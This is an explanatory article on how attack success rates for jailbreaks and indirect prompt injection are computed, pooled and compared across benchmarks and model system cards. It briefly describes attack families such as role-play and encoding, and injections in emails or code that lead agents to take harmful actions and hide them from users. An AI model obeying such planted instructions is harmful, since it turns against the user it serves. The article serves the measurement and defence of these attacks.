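# Attack success rate and single-number resistance scores: what they summarise and what they hide

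## What an attack success rate counts

Attack success rate (ASR) is the standard measure of how easily people can get an AI system to do something it should refuse to do. It is the number of cases in which an attack worked divided by the number of cases tried. Researchers use it to argue that one attack method beats another, and developers use it to check whether a new safeguard helped or whether one system is more vulnerable than another. The harder part is deciding what counts as a case and when an attack has worked, and published rates use different definitions of both.

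### The parts of a test

The target of a test is the model or system under attack, together with its settings and safeguards. The same model can answer differently under different settings, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's text) or the temperature (the amount of randomness in each reply). Some targets are bare models, while others are products with separate filters that screen inputs and outputs.

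A goal is the one forbidden result an attacker wants from the target, such as a usable guide to setting up a phishing website. An attempt is one try at a goal, and it yields one response. The wording can change between attempts while the goal stays the same. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test suite from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses "seed prompt" for the harmful request in plain words and "attack prompt" for the same request after an attack has transformed it. The benchmark has 264 seed prompts.

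Testers sort attacks in two easily confused ways. An attack family is a group of attacks that share a method, such as role-play or encoding the request in a cipher. A harm category is the subject of the attacker's goal, such as privacy or violent crime. Any method can be used for any subject, so the two form a grid. Maple and colleagues spread their seeds evenly over eleven harm categories, with 24 in each, and separately assign each attack to one place in a taxonomy of methods, based on its dominant mechanism.

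The judge comes last, and may be a person, a list of refusal phrases to search for, or another language model. It scores each response 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. The score should depend on whether the response delivers what the attacker originally wanted, even if the request was disguised as a story. The ASR keeps only this score, however long or detailed the response was.

Most published rates concern jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get the model to break its own rules. Anyone harmed is someone else, such as a person who later receives a phishing email the model wrote. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model reads while working for its user, who is usually the victim. The attacker's goal in a jailbreak is usually a piece of text, while in an injection it tends to be an action, such as sending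 the user's files to an outside address.

Maple and colleagues point to WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, which distinguishes between an agent that is diverted from the user's task and one that completes the attacker's. Suppose 100 planted instructions divert an agent 40 times, and it completes the attacker's task in 10 of those cases. The ASR is 40% or 10%, depending on which outcome the tester counts. There is no reason to expect either figure to match the same model's jailbreak rate, so a table that reports an ASR should name the kind of attack.

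### Successes divided by what?

The basic formula is

ASR = successes ÷ cases

and the trouble is in the denominator. One common definition uses attempts. It appears in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, an online directory of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, where the formula is successful adversarial attacks divided by all adversarial attempts. The OECD attaches a disclaimer that it neither vets nor endorses the entries, so nobody should take this for an official standard.

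Jailbreak researchers mostly divide by the number of goals instead. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the usual version, which takes n goals, allows up to K responses for each, scores a goal as 1 if any response passes the judge and 0 otherwise, and averages the scores. The standard formula in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) also counts a successfully attacked request once, whether the attack needed a single query or its whole budget. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that the name "attack success rate" is misleading because it sounds like the share of attacks that succeed, when most studies report the share of goals that the attacker reached.

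An example shows how far apart the two can be. A tester has 100 goals and makes 5 attempts at each, which is 500 attempts. The judge passes 30 responses, and those 30 belong to 12 different goals. By attempt the ASR is 30/500, or 6%. By goal it is 12/100, or 12%. And 12 was only one possibility, because the same 30 successes could have fallen otherwise:

| Goals reached | Successes per reached goal | ASR by attempt | ASR by goal |
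|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 6% | 6% |
| 12 | 2.5 on average | 6% | 12% |
| 30 | 1 | 6% | 30% |

If every goal gets k attempts, the success rate by goal is at least the rate by attempt and at most k times that rate, because S successes must fall on at least S/k goals and at most S. The two rates are certain to be equal only when each goal gets one attempt. Otherwise, a reader can't work out one from the other without knowing how the successes were spread across the goals.

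Both denominators are valid. The rate by attempt measures how often a single attempt works. The rate by goal measures how much of the forbidden material someone can get within the allowed number of attempts, which is closer to what an attacker cares about, since one good answer is enough. But the rate by goal rises as the tester allows more attempts, and with enough of them it can no longer show differences between systems.

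Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Distillability of LLM Security Logic*, collected data that make this visible. For each harmful question they wrote 75 differently worded attack prompts and sent each one 20 times, for a total of 1,500 attempts per question and model. On questions from JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests, they got at least one success on every question from all three models: 100% across the board. The average by attempt was about 41% for a Qwen model, 63% for a Llama model and 69% for GPT-4o-mini. Anyone who saw only the first set of figures would think the three models equally weak. (The absolute levels deserve some caution, as the researchers themselves warn that their successes do not show that they had truly jailbroken a vast number of dangerous questions.)

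Researchers usually count by goal, but not always. Maple and colleagues define an attack's ASR as the share of responses under attack that violate their safety standard. One seed prompt can appear under several attacks, so the same goal can appear several times in the denominator of their pooled figures.

### From classifiers to chatbots

The attack success rate (ASR) is older than chatbots. Researchers first used it for attacks on classifiers, which are models that label an input, such as marking a film review "positive" or "negative". The attacker changes a few words so that a person would still read the review the same way but the model changes its label. In *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark of such altered texts, the ASR is the share of inputs the model got right before the attack that it gets wrong afterwards. Leaving out the inputs it already got wrong is sensible, because the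 attack did not cause those errors. The printed formula puts the fraction inside the sum, which would mean dividing by zero for every input the model first got wrong, but it is evidently meant to divide one total by another. *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repeats the formula as a measure of robustness for language models.

Even then, papers defined the term differently. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) uses the total number of attacks as the denominator. *TextDecepter* (2020) defines ASR as the model's accuracy before the attack minus its accuracy afterwards. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 texts correctly and an attack flips 450 of those, the ASR is 450/900, or 50%, by the *Adversarial GLUE* definition. By the *TextDecepter* definition, accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, so the ASR is 45 percentage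 points. Dividing by total attacks gives 50% if the attacker skips the 100 texts the model already got wrong, and 45% if the attacker tries all 1,000 and counts only the 450 as successes.

Zhang and colleagues credit the 2023 GCG paper with making ASR popular for jailbreaks. GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, is an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model more likely to comply when appended to a harmful request. The measure kept its name but now counted something different. When a model classifies film reviews, a tester can check whether it still gives the correct label, but a chatbot's reply has no correct label, so somebody has to decide what counts as success. Maple and colleagues find three thresholds in use: the model does not explicitly refuse, it makes a substantive attempt at an answer, or its answer fulfils the harmful purpose. They name the lack of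 a standard definition as one reason they could not always reproduce the success rates in the original attack papers.

Jailbreak testers also tend to drop the old restriction to inputs that the model first got right. The equivalent would be to count only goals that the target refuses when asked plainly. The jailbreak formulas of Nguyen and colleagues and of Maple and colleagues have no such filter, so they count a success even when the target would have answered without an attack. Testers can address this by reporting a baseline next to the rate. Across the eight models in the MLCommons benchmark, 11.08% of responses to plain seed prompts violated the standard, against 18.65% under attack. A reader who saw only the 18.65% would credit the attacks with many failures that needed no attack.

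### The rate and the quantity it estimates

An attack success rate describes the result of one test, but people usually want to know which system is safer or which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published comparisons often fail to support such conclusions.

They explain the problem with a clinical trial. Suppose doctors assign patients at random to a new treatment or to the standard one, and after three years 65% of the first group are alive against 40% of the second. These percentages are indisputable as a description of those patients. But the doctors want to draw a conclusion about future patients, so they treat the percentages as estimates of survival in the whole population of people with the disease, which they can't observe directly. Statisticians call that unobserved quantity the estimand. Calling the new treatment "superior" also assumes that three-year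 survival is the right measure, an assumption that side effects or cost might undermine.

The reasoning about the two treatments also applies to two jailbreak methods with ASRs of 65% and 40% on the same system. The observed rates are estimates, and the claim that one method is better concerns the estimands, the underlying quantities being estimated. Chouldechova and colleagues then change the trial so that the doctors compare two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the old. No medical journal would accept this comparison, and enrolling more patients would not fix it. They argue that attack studies regularly make the equivalent comparison, for instance when one method gets hundreds of tries per goal and the other gets one.

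What, then, is the estimand of an ASR? Their answer is a probabilistic threat model, which has three components:

- Success criteria, written s: the rule that settles which responses really are undesirable. The judge is only a stand-in for s, and often a poor one.
- A distribution of goals, written D: the whole population of harmful requests that the tester cares about, of which the benchmark's list is a sample.
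- Attack conditions, written C: what the attacker knows, what access and resources the attacker has, and any other constraints on the attack.

In the simplest case, with one response per goal, the estimand is the probability that a random goal from D, attacked under conditions C, produces a response that meets s. In symbols, with P for the goal and R for the response,

α = Pr[ s(R; P) = 1 ], where P ~ D

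and the ASR is the tester's estimate of α. If the tester allows several attempts, the rule for combining them becomes part of the definition too.

If the 100 goals in the earlier example were a random sample from D, the 12 successes would give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 20% for the true rate. That is wide enough to cover many of the differences that people read into such figures. The interval accounts only for chance in the sampling. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that their seeds are not a random sample of each hazard, so an interval computed from them would not apply to the hazard as a whole.

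Small differences in the conditions can greatly change what an attack success rate measures. An attacker may tune an attack on the same goals used for scoring or on a separate set. The attacker may also have to use one template for every goal, or may be free to pick the best template for each, which can only raise the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one group of researchers used "Top-1" for the success rate of the single best template, while another used it for the share of goals that at least one variant reached. Numbers with the same label in two papers may therefore not be comparable.

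From this they derive two conditions that are together enough to make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that it make sense to compare the estimands and that the comparison bear on the claim. A tester could define undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, but the result would have no bearing on safety. The second, measurement validity, concerns the step from estimand to number. The goals on the list have to represent the goals that matter, and the judge's verdicts have to match the success criteria, because a judge that errs more often on one system than on another can produce a gap where none exists.

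Running an identical test on two systems doesn't guarantee that their attack success rates are comparable. If a developer has trained the newer of two models on the benchmark's questions, the test no longer measures the same thing in both. Some comparisons also don't need an identical test. To compare a system's behaviour in English and in French, testers need one shared definition of the harm but different prompts in each language.

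These conditions are hard to meet, and a tester can never fully verify the second because nobody has direct access to s. The best available check is to compare the judge's decisions with careful human ones and publish its errors for each target and attack method. The first condition is much easier to meet and mainly requires researchers to disclose how they computed the rate. Yet Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and that published code often omits the computation. Then a reader can't tell whether two rates measure the same kind of quantity.

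None of this affects the other use of attack testing, which is to find weaknesses. One working jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, whatever the denominator. But as Nguyen and colleagues point out, it does not establish how consistently the attack succeeds or how much effort it takes, which are the questions people use a rate to answer.

A resistance score is 100 minus the attack success rate in percent, so the target of the 500 attempts in the example scores 94 or 88, depending on the denominator.

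## The overall rate and the rate in each category

The same overall ASR can come from very different rates in each subject. Suppose an attacker reaches 12 of 100 goals, and 20 of the 100 concern fraud. If all 12 successes are in fraud, the attacker reaches 60% of the fraud goals and none of the others. If the successes are spread evenly, the attacker reaches about 12% of the goals in each subject. The overall ASR is 12% in both cases, so testers usually sort the goals into categories and calculate a rate for each.

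The rate within a category is the same fraction as before, restricted to that category. If category c has n_c cases and the judge counts s_c of them as successes, then

ASR_c = s_c ÷ n_c

### Pooled and equal-weight averages

The usual overall rate is pooled: the tester adds up the successes in every category and divides by N, the total number of cases. Since s_c equals n_c × ASR_c, the pooled rate has two equivalent forms:

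pooled ASR = Σ s_c ÷ N = Σ (n_c ÷ N) × ASR_c

The overall rate across all cases is an average of the category rates, weighted by each category's share of the cases. The test-maker sets those weights, often without meaning to. A test with 60 cybercrime requests and 10 privacy requests gives cybercrime six times the weight of privacy, even if the only reason is that cybercrime requests were easier to write.

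The alternative is to average the category rates themselves, so that each of the C categories counts the same:

equal-weight ASR = (1 ÷ C) × Σ ASR_c

Machine-learning researchers call these the micro and macro averages. In the fraud example, with "fraud" and "everything else" as the two categories, the pooled rate is 12% and the equal-weight rate is (60% + 0%) ÷ 2, or 30%.

The pooled rate minus the average of the category rates equals the covariance between category size and category rate, divided by the average category size. The pooled rate is therefore higher than the average when larger categories tend to be more vulnerable, and lower when smaller ones do. The two are equal when that covariance is zero, as it always is when the categories are all the same size. For example, Nguyen and colleagues tried the same 50 goals on each of three models. Under their most lenient judge, one translation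 attack succeeded on 92%, 100% and 96% of the goals. The average is 96%, and so is the pooled rate of 144 out of 150.

When categories differ in size, it helps to see both averages. *Gate AI* (2026), a security benchmark built from many separate datasets, reports both and treats a large gap between them as a sign that the sources behave differently and need a closer look. In *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for models of DNA whose 100 tasks fall into 13 categories of very uneven size, switching between the two averages left the ranking of 40 models almost unchanged (a rank correlation of 0.988). How the categories are weighted matters little when the same models lead in most of them.

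They matter more when models have different weaknesses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results for indirect prompt injection on three surfaces, or parts of a computer system the model works with: a coding environment, a computer's graphical interface and a web browser. The table shows the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded against Opus 5 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, with extended thinking on and added safeguards off. The last two rows are calculated from Anthropic's counts.

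| Surface | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| Computer use | 1 of 14 (7.1%) | 4 of 14 (28.6%) |
| Browser use | 11 of 129 (8.5%) | 9 of 129 (7.0%) |
| Pooled | 13.7% | 10.9% |
| Equal-weight | 16.1% | 17.7% |

Sonnet 5 is the safer model by the pooled rate and Opus 5 by the equal-weight rate, but neither ranking is very reliable. The browser scenarios dominate the pooled rate because there are 129 of them. In the equal-weight rate, the 14 computer-use scenarios carry a third of the weight, so the result of one scenario changes the average by 2.4 points. If Sonnet 5 had failed in three of them instead of four, its average would be 15.3% and it would rank as safer by this rate too. The attacker also gets 200 attempts per scenario on the first two surfaces and 10 in the browser, and Anthropic reports the surfaces in separate tables.

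*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), a study of capability tests, uses a "profile gap" to measure what such totals hide. The profile gap is the average absolute difference between two models across categories. For these rates, the profile gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 is 12.7 points, while their equal-weight averages differ by only 1.6 points. In the study, 29.5% of model pairs changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports.

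Neither average is correct in general. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, the weights are part of D, the population of goals the tester cares about. A company that wants to know how often attacks succeed on its own product should weight the categories by how often attackers try each one there. If nobody knows those frequencies, equal weights are a reasonable default, though the tester is still choosing how much each category counts.

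### How the better model can get the worse total

If two models face different mixes of cases, the pooled rate can rank them the wrong way round. Suppose testers try 100 goals on model X and 100 on model Y:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 32 of 80 (40%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |
| Model Y | 10 of 20 (50%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

X has a lower ASR than Y in both categories, but its overall ASR is almost twice as high because it faced four times as many goals from category 1, which is hard for both models. On X's mix of goals, Y would score 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%, which is 9 points worse than X. Y's easier mix lowers its overall ASR by 24 points, more than enough to offset that difference.

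Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It can't happen if both models' averages use the same category weights. If X's rate is lower in every category, its average is then lower too, whatever the weights. Weighting the categories equally, for example, gives X 22.5% and Y 30%.

An overall result can also mislead without reversing the trends within its categories. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether training a language model against one kind of bias makes other biases worse. The combined results showed no such effect, but the results for ambiguous contexts alone showed significantly worse behaviour on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

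A full reversal needs unequal mixes, which are easy to get in practice. The most obvious cause is comparing totals from two different test suites, such as two developers' own. The mixes can also become unequal within one suite when cases drop out. An agent might time out, or its test environment might crash, and long tasks probably crash more often than short ones. If one model loses many cases in its weakest category, its total improves even though the model is no more resistant. *PACE* (2026), a paper on a defence for AI agents, guards against this by reporting technical failures as a separate rate. It moves any result with more than 5% technical failures from the main table to an appendix, along with the causes.

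Unequal numbers of attempts have the same effect when the tester counts by attempt. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, calculates its headline rate this way, so a case with 20 attempts weighs 20 times as much as a case with one. The problem is worse if the attacker stops at the first success, because the weakest cases then get the fewest attempts and so the least weight. If the attacker reaches one goal on the first attempt and fails all 20 attempts at a second, the attacker has reached half the goals, but the rate by attempt is 1/21, or about 5%.

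Sometimes a model's behaviour affects which cases count. In an earlier post on its browser defences, Anthropic calculated the ASR as a percentage of the attacks each model encountered, and each figure was based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. If a model never opens the page with the hidden instructions, that attack is not included in its denominator. For the Opus 5 browser test, Anthropic chose environments in which the model always encounters the attack.

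### Three ways to divide the cases

Jailbreak benchmarks usually divide cases by harm category. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) sort 100 misuse behaviours into ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies. They wrote 55% of the behaviours and took the rest from older collections. The attack success rates for each category show which subjects the target handles badly, assuming the items are in fact harmful.

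Other researchers break the rate down by attack family. Wang (2026), in *AttackEval*, wrote 25 injection prompts for each of ten families and tried them against filters of increasing strength. Against the strongest filter, success ranged from 12% for prompts that assign the model a new role to 76% for prompts in disguised or encoded text. Against a simple keyword filter, the role prompts reached 68%, the second-highest rate. The evidence is weak because the target was a simulated email assistant and an attack counted as successful if it got past the filter, regardless of what the model would have done next. The results still illustrate that the order of the families can depend heavily on the defence, which a single average over the families would hide.

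Tests of agents often separate their results by surface, as in the table for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, because an injection in a code repository reaches the model by a different route than one on a web page.

A rate along one of these axes says nothing about a rate along another, and even two complete sets of category rates can leave out the important part. Suppose a tester tries 20 goals in each combination of two subjects and two attack families:

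| | Role-play | Encoding | Both families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Privacy | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Both subjects | 12 of 40 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |

The target resists every attack in two of the four combinations of subject and attack family, and fails most of the time in the other two. The rates by category hide this because they are the same for every subject and for every attack family. A target with 6 successful attacks in every combination would have exactly the same totals, so the full grid is needed to distinguish the two targets.

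Even within one type of test, a model can rank last in one category and first in another. Anthropic also tested how models respond when the user asks for harm. Opus 5 refused 89.00% of malicious coding requests, the lowest share of the four models compared, and 93.75% of malicious computer-use tasks, the highest share of the five models compared.

### How little a small category can show

Reporting more categories, or the whole grid, can show differences that the overall rate hides, but it leaves fewer cases behind each rate. JailbreakBench has 100 behaviours in ten categories, an average of ten per category, which is too few to estimate a rate precisely.

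The clearest example is a category with no successes at all. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any true rate above the limit would produce a clean result less than one time in twenty.

| Cases, all without a success | Upper limit on the true rate |
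|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For larger samples, 3 ÷ n is a good approximation. A target with no failures in a category of ten may still fail a quarter of the time.

When there are some successes, a Wilson interval is a good choice. It contains every true rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). The usual textbook interval uses the observed rate in place of p in that formula, so with zero successes it has zero width and shows no uncertainty. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, uses Wilson intervals because several of its rates are close to 0 or 1.

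One success in ten cases gives a Wilson interval of 2% to 40%, and ten in a hundred gives 6% to 17%. A hundred cases are still too few to separate attacks of similar strength. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) compares attacks on models that read images, with 100 cases per model. Against Gemini 3.5 Flash, the paper's new method reached 85%, with an interval of 76.7% to 90.7%, while two other attacks reached 84% and 81%. The paper advises caution about a one-point lead.

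Readers of a table of categories also tend to look for the worst one, and chance alone will usually produce a candidate. If a target has a true rate of 10% in each of ten categories, and each category has ten goals, then on average three or four categories will show no successes, and there is about an even chance that at least one will show 30% or more. The table would seem to show strengths and weaknesses that don't exist. Testers can correct for making many comparisons, but *Breaking the Assumptions* does not do so across its 30 combinations of attack and target, and treats the marks on high values as descriptive only.

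*SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a test of attacks on AI agents, has 155 cases in 30 risk categories. The researchers ran a subset of 60 cases three times to see how much the results varied. In 16 of the 30 categories, the number of successes was the same each time. But the subset has only two cases per category, so each rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The researchers therefore treat these results as diagnostic patterns, don't rank the categories, and print the counts with their denominators. Printing the counts is good practice for any small category, because a rate of "50%" alone doesn't show that there were only two cases.

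All these limits assume that the cases are independent, but repeated attempts on the same scenario are not. In the computer-use test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%), all in one of the 14 scenarios. Treating the attempts as independent gives an interval of 0.3% to 0.9%, which is far too narrow because the result depends heavily on whether the test included that scenario.

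A better method is to resample whole scenarios. A computer draws 14 scenarios at random from the 14, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ASR. It does this a thousand times or more and keeps the middle 95% of the results. Here that gives an interval of 0% to 1.6%. *Cortex* uses this method. So does *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents' memory, because many of its queries belong to the same case. The method isn't informative when the test found no successes, because every resample then has none either and the interval shrinks to zero.

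### Zero successes in 129 browser scenarios

The Opus 5 system card reports a result of this kind. Anthropic tested the model in 129 browser environments containing injections by professional attackers, with ten attempts in each. With "auto mode" on, no attempt succeeded, with or without extended thinking. Auto mode combines probes that look for hidden instructions in incoming material with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

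The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is generous, although the article explains that the 0% attack success rate depends on auto mode. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios with thinking on and in 15 with it off. The 0% therefore describes the model and its safeguards together.

If the 129 scenarios are independent draws, the upper limit on the share in which an attacker succeeds within ten attempts is about 2.3%. This is a good result, but one scenario in fifty could still be open to attack.

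Counting all 1,290 attempts would make the limit too low, at about 0.2%, because success depends on the scenario. Without safeguards and with thinking on, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, or about 48. If those successes had fallen at random, they would have been spread over about 40 scenarios, but they occurred in only 11. Ten failures in the same scenario therefore count for much less than ten failures in different ones. Even counting 129 scenarios may make the limit too low. If they were really 43 groups of three near-copies, the limit would rise to 6.7%.

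The auto-mode test is even weaker evidence for comparing models, because the safeguards blocked nearly every attack and left too few failures to tell the models apart. Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, had no failures, and the older Opus 4.8 had one. One failure in 129 gives an upper limit of 3.6%, so the test can't show that Opus 5 is safer than Opus 4.8. The difference is clear without safeguards, where Opus 5 failed in 11 scenarios and Opus 4.8 in 81 with thinking on.

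Anthropic curated these environments, so like the MLCommons seeds they are not a random sample, and the limit doesn't apply to the web as a whole. It also doesn't account for mistakes by the program that checks whether an attack succeeded, or for new methods that attackers find later. But real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up they face and can't retry freely without being noticed, so the true rate in everyday use may be lower. An interval doesn't show whether these errors together make the estimate too high or too low.

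### A competition with 272,000 attempts

A much larger test has the same problems. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models by planting injections in emails, code comments and similar places. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

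The participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, for a pooled rate of 3.2%. Rates for individual models ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of them broke at least once. By surface, the results were:

| Surface | Scenarios | ASR by attempt | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | 4.82% | 4.68–4.96% |
| Computer use | 8 | 3.13% | 2.96–3.31% |
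| Coding | 15 | 2.51% | 2.41–2.62% |

The equal-weight average of the three surfaces is 3.5%, slightly above the pooled rate. Participants chose their own models and scenarios, so their choices determined the weights in the pooled rate. The two averages may also cover slightly different cases, because the researchers left a pilot round with four scenarios out of their final results.

Participants could try an attack, read the agent's reply and then decide whether to submit the attempt for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts. The published ASR divides by all attempts, so unsubmitted attempts count as failures. Dividing by submissions instead would give 12.8%.

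The very narrow intervals would support a ranking of the surfaces if the attempts were independent, but the 50 most active participants account for about 88% of the activity, and one attack template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The computer-use rate comes from only eight scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues also built the coding scenarios from real transcripts but simulated parts of the others, and they suggest this difference may explain the lower rate for coding. The table is therefore good evidence about these 41 scenarios but much weaker evidence that coding agents are safer in general.

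The models weren't all tested on the same mix of scenarios. DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and SecAlign 70B can't process images, so their results exclude the computer-use scenarios, and GPT-5.1 was added only for the second main round. This matters most for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose rate was highest on computer use, at 16.2%, compared with 8.9% on tool use. Its overall rate of 8.5% includes computer use, while Kimi K2's 4.8% does not. The researchers note that Gemini would still rank last without computer use, but by a much smaller margin.

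The broad order of the models is more reliable. Most of them faced 130 to 160 different participants, the order stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated, and the seventeenfold gap between the best and the worst is too large for the mix to explain. It is less clear what the low rates mean for a defender. Attackers succeeded in only 0.5% of their attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, but over about 12,000 attempts they broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

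## How the number of attempts changes the rate

An attacker who fails can usually try again, so they may reach a goal even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. Testers measure this with ASR at k, the share of goals that the attacker reaches at least once within k attempts. ASR at 1 is called the one-shot ASR. How quickly ASR rises with k depends on how much the chance of success varies between goals, and on whether a failed attempt changes the next one's chance of success.

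### The same chance every time

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case the attacker succeeds at least once, so

chance of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At first, the chance of at least one success grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, even though the target's resistance stays the same. With p at 1%, ten attempts give a 9.6% chance. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that this rises to about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400.

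If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs roughly 0.69 ÷ p attempts for an even chance of at least one success, which is 69 attempts at 1% and 693 at 0.1%. A developer who cuts p to a tenth of its value forces the attacker to make about ten times as many attempts. This is a serious obstacle if each attempt costs money or risks detection, but a minor one if a script can send thousands of requests overnight.

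### When some goals are easier than others

Real goals are not equally hard. If goal i has its own chance p_i, and the attempts at it are still independent, the expected rate over n goals is

ASR at k = (1 ÷ n) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

The one-shot ASR is the average of the p_i. Putting that average into the simple formula overestimates the ASR for k above 1 whenever the p_i differ between goals. Raising a goal's chance per attempt from 0% to 10% adds 65 percentage points to its chance of being achieved within ten attempts, while raising it from 10% to 20% adds only 24. Hard goals therefore lower the ASR by more than easy goals raise it, compared with a set of goals that all have the average chance.

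Four invented targets show how much this can matter:

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10% on every goal | 10% | 65% | 100% |
| B: 20% on half the goals, 0% on the rest | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| C: 100% on a tenth of the goals, 0% on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| D: 5% on every goal | 5% | 40% | 99% |

A test with one attempt per goal gives targets A, B and C the same success rate. With enough attempts, each target's rate approaches the share of goals on which the attacker has any chance of success, which is 100% for A and 10% for C. Target D's rate is half of C's after one attempt but four times C's after ten.

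Anthropic's browser test provides real examples of this. For the results without safeguards and with extended thinking on, the table compares the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within ten attempts to the share the simple formula predicts from the rate per attempt. Anthropic published the rates, and the predictions are calculated from them.

| Model | ASR by attempt | Predicted for 10 attempts | Scenarios reached within 10 |
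|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 8.9% | 7.0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 31.4% | 8.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 97.7% | 62.8% |

Opus 5 fails four times as often as Sonnet 5 per attempt, but the two are nearly level in the number of scenarios with at least one failure. Sonnet 5 had about 12 failures across nine scenarios, so most of those scenarios had only one. Opus 5's failures were concentrated in a few scenarios, which makes it closer to target C.

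Testers who make more than k attempts per goal can estimate ASR at k from their records. If a goal fell in c of m attempts, the chance that k attempts drawn at random from those m include at least one success is

1 − C(m − c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. Two successes in 20 attempts give an estimate of 45% for k = 5. The tester then averages these estimates over the goals. This works for repeated tries whose order doesn't matter. For an attack that builds on its own failures, the tester should instead note the attempt at which each goal first fell, which is enough to draw the whole curve up to the budget.

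### Three points on a curve for Claude Opus 4.5

Developers have started to publish rates at more than one attempt count, so anyone can test the simple formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The second row below shows the rates the formula gives if every goal has the same 4.7% chance of success on each attempt. The other two use invented mixes of easy and hard goals, chosen to fit the reported rates.

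| | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% | – |
| 4.7% on every goal | 4.7% | 38.2% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 7.5% on 63% of goals, 0% on the rest | 4.7% | 34.1% | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| 7.75% on 60% of goals, 0.08% on the rest | 4.7% | 33.5% | 63.1% | 82.0% |

Assuming that every goal is equally difficult gives a tolerable fit at ten attempts but a bad one at 100, where it predicts that attacks will succeed against almost every goal. Attacks still failed against 37% of them. Both mixed targets come within about half a percentage point of all three reported figures, so differences in difficulty between goals are enough to explain the curve.

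The two mixes give different results beyond this point, though. In the first, the attacker has already achieved every goal it can, while in the second another 900 attempts would achieve a further fifth of the goals. The published data points don't show which mix is closer to the truth, so they don't establish 63% as a ceiling.

Extrapolating further requires an assumption about how the chances are spread. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) summarise SABER, a method in which researchers assume that the p_i follow a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) and use about 100 samples to predict the rate at 1,000. On the Opus 4.5 figures, a Beta distribution fitted to the first two points predicts about 85% at 100 attempts, which is 22 points too high. Three rounded figures from one benchmark are a weak test of the method, but the error is a reason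 to check any such prediction against real attempts.

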